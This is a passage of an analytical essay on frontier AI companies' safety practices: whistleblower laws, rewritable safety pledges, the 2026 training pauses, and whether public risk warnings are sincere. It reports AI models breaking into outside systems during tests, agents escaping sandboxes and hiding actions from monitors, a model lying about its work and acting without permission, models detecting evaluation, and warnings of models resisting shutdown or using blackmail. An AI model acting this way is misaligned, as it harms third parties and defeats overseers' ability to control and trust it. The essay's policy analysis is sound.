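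An employee therefore has to judge whether an uncertain danger is large enough, and of the right kind, before she knows whether the law protects her. She may not know whether she is "covered" either. The law might cover a security engineer but not a pretraining researcher, and courts may have to decide. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that the law gives employees a heavy moral responsibility to say what the risks are.

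SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists aren't on the list, so the law wouldn't protect someone for talking to Axios. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a report if nobody has broken the law, and LawAI found no federal agency with established authority over these risks.

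SB 53 makes it easier for a covered employee to win a lawsuit if her company retaliates against her for a protected report. She only has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. The law might not help the executive OpenAI fired in January, since concerns about child safety may not meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

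The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in under 11 minutes. Damages from a lawsuit could be a stronger deterrent. Nobody can yet say how often employees use the law, because the attorney general doesn't have to start publishing yearly summaries until January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

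### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and would not apply California's threshold of 50 casualties. It would also cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

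Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to compare current law with Grassley's bill. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might break out of its test environment and had warned the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them. Under the bill, they would have had a much stronger claim, provided they reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific.

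Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

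If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Sanders is expected to chair the Senate committee responsible for it, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. These changes may help it pass, although it has always had Republican support.

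Congress could also weaken employees' existing protection by replacing state laws with a federal law that protects them less. A House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state safety laws for frontier AI, including California's, with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, one of the bill's two authors was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

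### Do the most careful people leave?

Hirschman noticed that when a product gets worse, the customers who care most about quality are often the first to stop buying it. They would also have complained the most, so the company loses its best critics. The same could happen at an AI company if the researchers most worried about safety are the first to resign.

For example, suppose 40 people review a new model and 10 of them would object to a risky release. If five of those 10 resign and the company replaces them with typical hires, a quarter of whom would object, the expected number of objectors falls to about six. If the resignations also discourage careful people from applying, the number could fall to five. The loss is larger if those who leave had the most experience or the most influence over executives.

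OpenAI's history partly fits this pattern. Anthropic's founders left in 2020 and 2021, and Leike and Kokotajlo left in 2024. But in 2026 OpenAI still employed Marcus Williams and others who were outspoken about their worries. No frontier company publishes how often its safety staff leave compared with its other researchers, so outsiders can't tell whether the more careful researchers leave faster.

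An employee who leaves may weaken one company and strengthen another organisation. Leike, for example, took his experience to Anthropic. The overall effect depends on where the person is most useful. If OpenAI is the company most likely to build superintelligence first, a careful researcher who leaves it for a safer competitor could make the world worse off, even if she does better work there.

Resigning can also make the remaining critics bolder, as Coxon's departure did with Hubinger and Marks. People who resign sometimes come back with more power. Paul Christiano is back at OpenAI as a director, so he can now vote on decisions he could only have advised on as an employee.

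## Do the companies hold back when their own warnings come true?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed some of their work in 2026, after their models broke into outside systems during tests. Most of these pauses lasted weeks, and neither company stopped developing more capable models. Their earlier promises to hold back had little influence on these decisions, because the companies had written those promises for other situations or had since rewritten them.

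### What the companies promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The idea is a good one because a leader no longer has to cut corners to stay ahead if its closest rival offers to help. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it has never announced that one is. OpenAI's president has just welcomed "the AGI era" with the company's own model, so OpenAI is unlikely to conclude that a rival will reach AGI first. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that AI developers "must continue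 to compete commercially and nationally" while agreeing on common standards. They could still honour the Charter if a rival qualified, but they seem to expect the competition to continue.

Anthropic committed in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training whenever its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite removed that pledge, and Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic may seldom have a large enough lead for its promise to require a delay.

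Anthropic had already changed a smaller promise. Its 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels, and the company said it would define level 4 before it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Claude Opus 4 became Anthropic's first level 3 model in May 2025, the policy gave rough capability thresholds for level 4 but left out the detailed tests the company had promised, which would warn when a model was getting close. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website didn't mention that the promise had been removed, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed the removal.

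Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Those conditions help, but if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can still lead the others to lower their standards.

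### Why a promise weakens when its author can rewrite it

A company that makes a safety promise doesn't yet know what keeping it will cost. Later, it can keep the promise, break it openly, or rewrite it to avoid breaking it. Suppose delaying a model would cost $5 billion and openly breaking a promise to delay would cost $8 billion in lost trust. A company that cared only about money would keep its promise. But if rewriting the promise first would cost only $1 billion in lost trust, the company would do that and save $4 billion.

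The strength of the promise therefore depends on how easily the company can get out of it. Rewriting the promise is usually easier than breaking it, because the company can present the new version as an update and few customers read the old one. The company also has more to lose by keeping the promise as it grows. OpenAI, for example, had no product to delay when it wrote the Charter.

A promise to pause might persuade rivals to hold back if they expect the company to keep it, but they have little reason to rely on a document that the company can change next month.

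In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024), who is married to Anthropic's president, defends promises that companies can revise. He compares them to a product that a company releases early and then improves. Researchers might need decades to understand AI risks well enough to write rigorous rules, and he thinks rough rules that companies try out may reduce more of the risk in time. He suggests that critics focus less on how rigorous a framework is and more on how often the company revises it and whether it eventually resolves the open questions.

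This is a good defence of changing a test that turned out not to work, but a weaker one of dropping the pledge to pause, because Anthropic had learned mostly about its competitors and governments, and much less about whether inadequate safeguards were dangerous. A pledge to pause is most useful when competitors are not pausing, which is also when a company most wants to rewrite it.

### The danger came before release

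In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its AI agents. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in late July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

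The companies had mostly promised to make models safe before releasing them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, the company delays a risky model's deployment or adds safeguards first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But these models did their damage while their developers were still testing them. Altman acknowledged the gap in September, saying that older safety frameworks had concentrated on finished models, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

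### What they held back

The companies responded with several pauses and delays, some of which covered training as well as release:

| Date (2026) | What the company held back | Trigger | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Research delays, and about 20% more computing power for the activity it monitors |
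| August | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Followed its models' break-ins during tests | Several weeks | No figure |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | "A real competitive cost", according to OpenAI |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception than its predecessor, and acting without permission | Permanent for this version | One skipped release |
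| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, until January | Part of its lead |
| November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Its tools for spotting misuse weren't good enough | Until they improve | No figure |
| November | Anthropic: using a new frontier model to help build better ones | The risk of recursive self-improvement | 14 days per model | No figure |

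### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, but continued smaller training runs to test its safeguards. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company cited the Hugging Face attack and the early results for Astra as its reasons for concern. Staff must now pause a model's activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

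When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. It started that run ten days later. On 1 September it classified Astra as critical for cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model with its strongest hacking abilities restricted. The release began less than a month after OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out the critical level.

A short pause can be long enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, thinks pacing should mean taking as long as it takes to meet a reasonable safety standard. If a company can fix a security problem in two weeks, making it wait six months adds little. OpenAI's pause was long enough only if it had fixed the problem, but another of its models got onto the internet on 20 September.

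During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out escapes that take more effort.

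In October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, also reported several vulnerabilities from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones affecting its live safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

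OpenAI showed a different kind of restraint when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for cancelling the release and being open about why. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. He has a point, because few customers want an assistant that lies about its work. The decision is therefore little evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved. OpenAI also planned to keep training the same underlying model for future versions.

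### Anthropic's delays

In August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its safeguards were strong enough for it to keep developing its most capable models. Because of the recent incidents, the report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of an unreleased system called Model 2, because the company's most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic kept Model 2 internal but used it heavily for coding and generating data.

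By the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some training environments for several weeks. In November, it announced the delay to pretraining, which no particular incident had prompted. Amodei said he wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic's published policy doesn't seem to have required the delay, so in this case the company did more than it had promised.

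Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start and will decide when it is ready. But the company had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic changed its schedule somehow. The longest delay, which got less attention, was to the Mythos models. Amodei says that Anthropic held them back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

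Investors didn't seem to mind the latest delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Funds that track a share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. But investors can't have thought it would do the company much harm.

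Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. Suppose it finishes one every six weeks, and each speeds up research by 10% compared with the one before. The 14-day wait would then leave researchers without the latest improvement for two weeks out of every six, slowing them down by about 3%. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would slow them down by 13% to 18% because they would always be at least one model behind.

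Anthropic exempts safety research, and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* notes that the company may lengthen the wait. The rule probably slows Anthropic very little for now, but it would matter more if AI systems began doing most of the research themselves, because even a two-week wait would then give people some time to study a model before it helped build the next one.

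### How fast the companies are still moving

The best outside evidence on Anthropic's speed comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at the company, from August to October, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

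Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own index, which combines scores on many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI tools accounted for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without those tools.

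METR said the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. But progress could also speed up further as AI takes over more research. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. People answer such polls quickly, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

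METR doesn't accept payment for its work, though the companies give it free access to their models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team about the findings. Readers can't judge that disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the more useful evidence is for judging the danger, the more likely Anthropic is to keep it secret.

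METR finished collecting data before Anthropic announced its November measures, so we can't use its estimate to judge how well they work, but it does give a sense of their size. Even if a six-week delay stopped all progress, a company moving at twice its old speed would still make nearly 1.8 years' worth of progress in a year (2 × 46/52). The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers can keep improving existing models while they wait.

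Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and two stronger models on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic.

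These releases don't prove that the companies ignored their own advice. They had probably trained the models months earlier, and a company can release small improvements often while taking more care over its next big training run. But outsiders can't easily recognise pacing if new models appear as often as before. In September, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond to OpenAI's cancelled release by holding back its own strongest models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Google's releases may have met that exception by November, which shows how easily one company's restraint can end when another carries on.

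### Staff, computing power and outside grades

Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and security, and plans to move more than 100 others. Anthropic says the pretraining delay helped it move people to security work, where they found and fixed over 18,000 problems in its internal systems. A total of 150 people would be about 3% of its 5,300 employees, though a larger share of its researchers and engineers.

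Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety, moving safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first while many other projects waited. The extra 20% of computing power in the table applies only to the model activity that OpenAI monitors, so it is much less than the share once promised to the superalignment team. OpenAI has also lost experienced people. Axios listed four recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who once led mission alignment.

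In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each and Google DeepMind a C for their safety practices. No company got better than a D for existential safety, meaning its preparation for controlling systems at least as capable as people. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, but a panel of outside experts does the grading. The grades predate the pauses and reassignments of 2026, and the break-ins.

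METR has more recently judged Anthropic on the narrower question of AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on this in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. Six months later, METR estimated that AI was already doing so at Anthropic.

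That finding also bears on Anthropic's remaining promises, because its scaling policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the policy alongside her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. McCandlish promised a separate report on where the company stood against its policy. Because Anthropic also decides whether the conditions have been met, it can weaken a commitment without rewriting it.

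### What would make Anthropic stop?

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes people can build AI safely, adding in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is stronger than any in the table, but its condition is difficult to meet. When a model breaks into another company's systems, that shows its developer hasn't made it safe, but it doesn't prove that safe AI is impossible, so an optimist can treat every such failure as a problem to solve before the next model.

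Suppose an executive starts out 90% sure that safe AI is possible, which is odds of 9 to 1. If a serious failure is twice as likely if safe AI is impossible, each one halves those odds, and after four independent failures his confidence has fallen to 36%. But he might reasonably expect many failures even if safe AI is possible. If each one is only 1.2 times as likely when safe AI is impossible, it takes 13 failures to bring his confidence below 50%, and the models could do a lot of damage before then.

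He also shouldn't need to be convinced that safety is impossible before deciding not to train the next model. A 10% chance that it would permanently escape human control would be reason enough, even if someone could make a safe version ten years later.

A more useful rule would require the company to stop unless it can show the next step is safe enough. OpenAI has moved towards this by writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's plans for safety cases would be a huge improvement if fully carried out, though he isn't sure they would be enough. How well this works depends on how strong the argument has to be, and for now OpenAI both writes the argument and decides whether to accept it.

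Amodei doesn't say who "we" are. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on risk assessments before more powerful training runs. That officer, McCandlish, is a co-founder with a large stake in the company. He may be entirely conscientious, but stopping would cost him a fortune, and he would have to tell his fellow co-founders that their strategy had failed.

Anthropic's board could overrule the executives, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors. But the directors would first have to recognise the danger, and they depend largely on staff and executives, most of whom own shares, to explain the evidence. The embedded evaluators could give the board a more independent view if Anthropic lets the evaluators see enough. Amodei wants Congress to go further and require testing by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release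 even if Anthropic still believed its model was safe.

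## Do the public warnings serve the companies' interests?

The warnings sometimes help the companies. But people at those companies were giving the same warnings before the companies had anything to sell, and they seem at least as worried in private. Self-interest is easier to see in the companies' lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for regulation in general, then opposed or tried to soften particular bills that would have bound them.

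### Three explanations

Some critics think the warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end civilisation implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims but presents the promised benefits as dangers. Vinsel was criticising outside commentators, but the idea also fits a company that makes frightening claims about its own product. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC after Coxon resigned that the posts shocked her but that some of it might be "PR and marketing" before the companies listed their shares.

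Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has for years accused AI companies of exaggerating what their systems can do. He doubts their financial forecasts too, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes him as seeing no "chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its sales projections. But Marcus also signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. He evidently thinks a company can oversell a technology that is still dangerous.

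Another explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. Advocates of open models, which anyone can download and run, often accuse AI companies of this. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting it and said talk of catastrophe helped people who wanted to ban open AI research. Meta was giving away its models at the time, so he had an interest too. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in 2025. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that some people in Silicon Valley see Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to shut out the competition.

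Anthropic would benefit if open models disappeared. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and that one from the Chinese company Moonshot costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there.

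Regulation could hurt these rivals in two ways. A law that costs every developer $10 million a year would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's recent annual revenue of $35 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. A rule that requires developers to monitor how people use their models is harder to fix, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

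The last explanation is that the people giving the warnings believe them. They also see things the public can't, since companies work with new models for weeks before releasing them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out. Sincere concern for safety is also good for sales if Amodei is right about what businesses want. He told Fortune that they want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

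So showing that a warning was profitable doesn't show that it was insincere. The explanations do make some different predictions:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Marketing | Warnings start when there is a product, stress its power more than its faults, and stop when they hurt sales. Executives are calmer in private. |
| Capture | Companies support specific laws that hurt smaller or open rivals, and sound most alarmed when talking to officials. |
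| Sincerity | Warnings start early, continue in private and sometimes cost the company something. Companies support laws that bind them too. |

### Early warnings and private ones

In 2011, Legg called AI the greatest risk of the century. Months before OpenAI was founded, Altman warned that AI might wipe people out. Neither had an AI product to advertise, but Legg had a young company that needed money and researchers, and Altman soon would. The warnings may have helped them recruit. But a founder who only wanted to impress investors could have talked about curing diseases instead.

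These warnings are good evidence of what Legg and Altman believed then, but weaker evidence of what a company with thousands of employees is doing now, because its press office can use a fear its founders sincerely held to serve the company's interests.

Within about two weeks in summer 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown or pause and released its most capable public model, while OpenAI proposed an international body with the power to slow AI development. Both companies also filed confidentially to sell shares, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. The timing looks suspicious, but these companies issue warnings and launch models so often that some warnings would fall near a launch by chance.

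Private conversations are a better test, and most of the evidence suggests the warnings are sincere. OpenAI's founders also worried about an AI dictatorship in their emails, which are especially useful evidence because the founders didn't expect the public to read them. Coxon says that executives admit to more fear in private than in the press. Amodei had been giving Axios's journalists similar warnings for years before Coxon resigned. Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter who visited Anthropic in 2023, wrote in a passage Willison quotes that "dread was a dominant theme" of his conversations. The staff knew they were talking to a reporter, though, so his account is weaker evidence than the emails.

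Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, claims that its staff are less frank with officials than with the public. He writes in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that co-founder Jack Clark talks about alignment in public but sounds much like OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk in meetings with government. Samin gives no record of these meetings. If he is right, Anthropic is misleading the people who most need to know. It would also be strange for a company trying to frighten governments into regulating its rivals to play down the risk to officials.

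### Which warnings cost something

A costly signal is an act that gives credible evidence of a belief because someone who didn't hold the belief would lose a lot by doing it. The Next Web considers both a sincere and a cynical reading of the companies. As part of the cynical reading, it notes that they give up nothing by calling for international coordination.

Suppose you think a company is equally likely to be sincere or just advertising. If 90% of sincere companies would publish a warning and 60% of insincere ones would too, seeing one should raise your confidence in the company's sincerity from 50% to 60%. If 50% of sincere companies would give up a major contract on principle but 10% of insincere ones would, seeing that instead should raise it from 50% to 83%.

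Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's demands was a signal of this kind. Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to them, and Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Few companies would choose a public fight with the president in the year they hope to list their shares. But the dispute was about weapons and surveillance, so it is evidence that Anthropic will put some of its principles ahead of its business interests, and little evidence of whether its leaders expect a catastrophe. The training delays of 2026 are more relevant to that question, though most were short.

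Other decisions went the opposite way. On 1 September, with its prospectus nearly ready, Anthropic released versions of its Fable and Mythos models that intervened less often in users' requests. Medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some users would see about 60% fewer on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Customers had complained about refusals of harmless requests. Removing only those refusals would not reduce safety, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic did that.

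How a company divides its resources is another signal. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. That seems low for a company whose head of alignment science puts the risk of extinction above 10%, but some safety research needs many people and little computing power. The company's spending on safety research would be a fairer measure, but the draft prospectus did not give that figure.

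Some of the warnings also make poor advertising. Anthropic told investors that its models may detect when it is testing them, and that this creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". An advertiser would want people to think Claude is powerful, but not that its maker has trouble checking whether it is safe. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that model misbehaviour raises doubts about whether AI companies can keep growing. The warnings may not be winning over the public either. Even before the latest ones, Axios described the companies as "in full panic" in September because they thought people disliked AI.

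### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must first publish a prospectus, which describes its business and its risks. Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages covered risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation.

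Wang and Soni (2026) read an earlier draft of Anthropic's IPO filing, which gave 80 pages to risks and 48 to the business (*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave about 38 pages to risks. Wang and Soni note that few companies, if any, have ever warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction.

These pages are weaker evidence of Anthropic's beliefs than their number suggests. American investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out an important risk, so lawyers list almost everything. Jay Ritter, who studies stock listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that a long list of risks is common. Anthropic's list also included the dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). After Hubinger said publicly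 that AI could kill everyone, Anthropic's lawyers could hardly leave that risk out.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus. He found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment as a fairly ordinary problem and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If the warnings were mainly meant to impress investors, they should have been most prominent there. A company that sincerely expected a catastrophe might also have said more, but its lawyers would have had a strong reason to object.

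The pages on the business are more revealing, because there Anthropic had to explain how it makes money:

| Subject | What Anthropic and Amodei told the public | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The industry should pace the frontier | A "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is inherent to staying at the frontier |
| AI that improves AI | Humans could lose meaningful oversight of development | Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this (Mowshowitz's reading) |
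| Safety work | Careful companies can pull their rivals towards better practice | It uses a lot of resources, its returns are unclear, and it could slow Anthropic relative to competitors |

Yeni Safak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic stopped releasing models for half a year, many customers would keep paying for the old ones, but some would leave if rivals kept improving theirs. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a safety one, to want any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

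When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 soon after Amodei's September essay, it explained that his call for pacing was mostly about future models that could fully automate AI research, according to Dagens PS. That explanation makes the release consistent with the essay, but it makes the company's business plan harder to reconcile with it. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that automating AI research, which Amodei wants to slow down, is the core of Anthropic's strategy. Anthropic also warned investors that AI-assisted research might advance its models faster than it can develop safeguards for them, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

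David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. But in a letter to prospective shareholders, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the founders wrote that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers".

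OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and has put the listing off, so outsiders can't yet compare what it tells the public with what it tells investors.

### What the share price can and can't tell us

If investors treated warnings as advertising, a company's shares might rise after a frightening one. Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83 and began trading on 19 November. The shares first fell below $83 on 24 November, when Axios published the anonymous staff warnings. On 30 November, when Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI and confirmed a delay to the company's next model, the shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45.

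Neither share price movement proves what caused it. By midday on 24 November the shares had fallen to $76, nearly 12% below the previous close, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) said the reason wasn't immediately clear. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* lists possible reasons, including a wider fall in technology shares, the cost of data centres and competition from open models. A filing late on 23 November had also shown that Dario and Daniela Amodei had each sold about $280 million of shares. Shares can also fall below their offer price without any warnings of extinction, as Facebook's did on their second day of trading in 2012.

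The rise on 30 November has at least as many possible explanations. Besides the purchases by index funds, MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* mentions an optimistic estimate of Anthropic's revenue, but it lists the delay as bad news. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, calls Amodei's essay the trigger but concedes that nobody can prove it. The financial site Motley Fool said the essay wasn't moving the price, according to *Anthropic-Aktie: Rebound-Tag mit Rekordkulisse*.

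The shares had also risen on the two previous trading days and opened on 30 November at $96.71, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). A third of the day's gain therefore came before regular trading began. The shares reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and had by then risen for six trading sessions.

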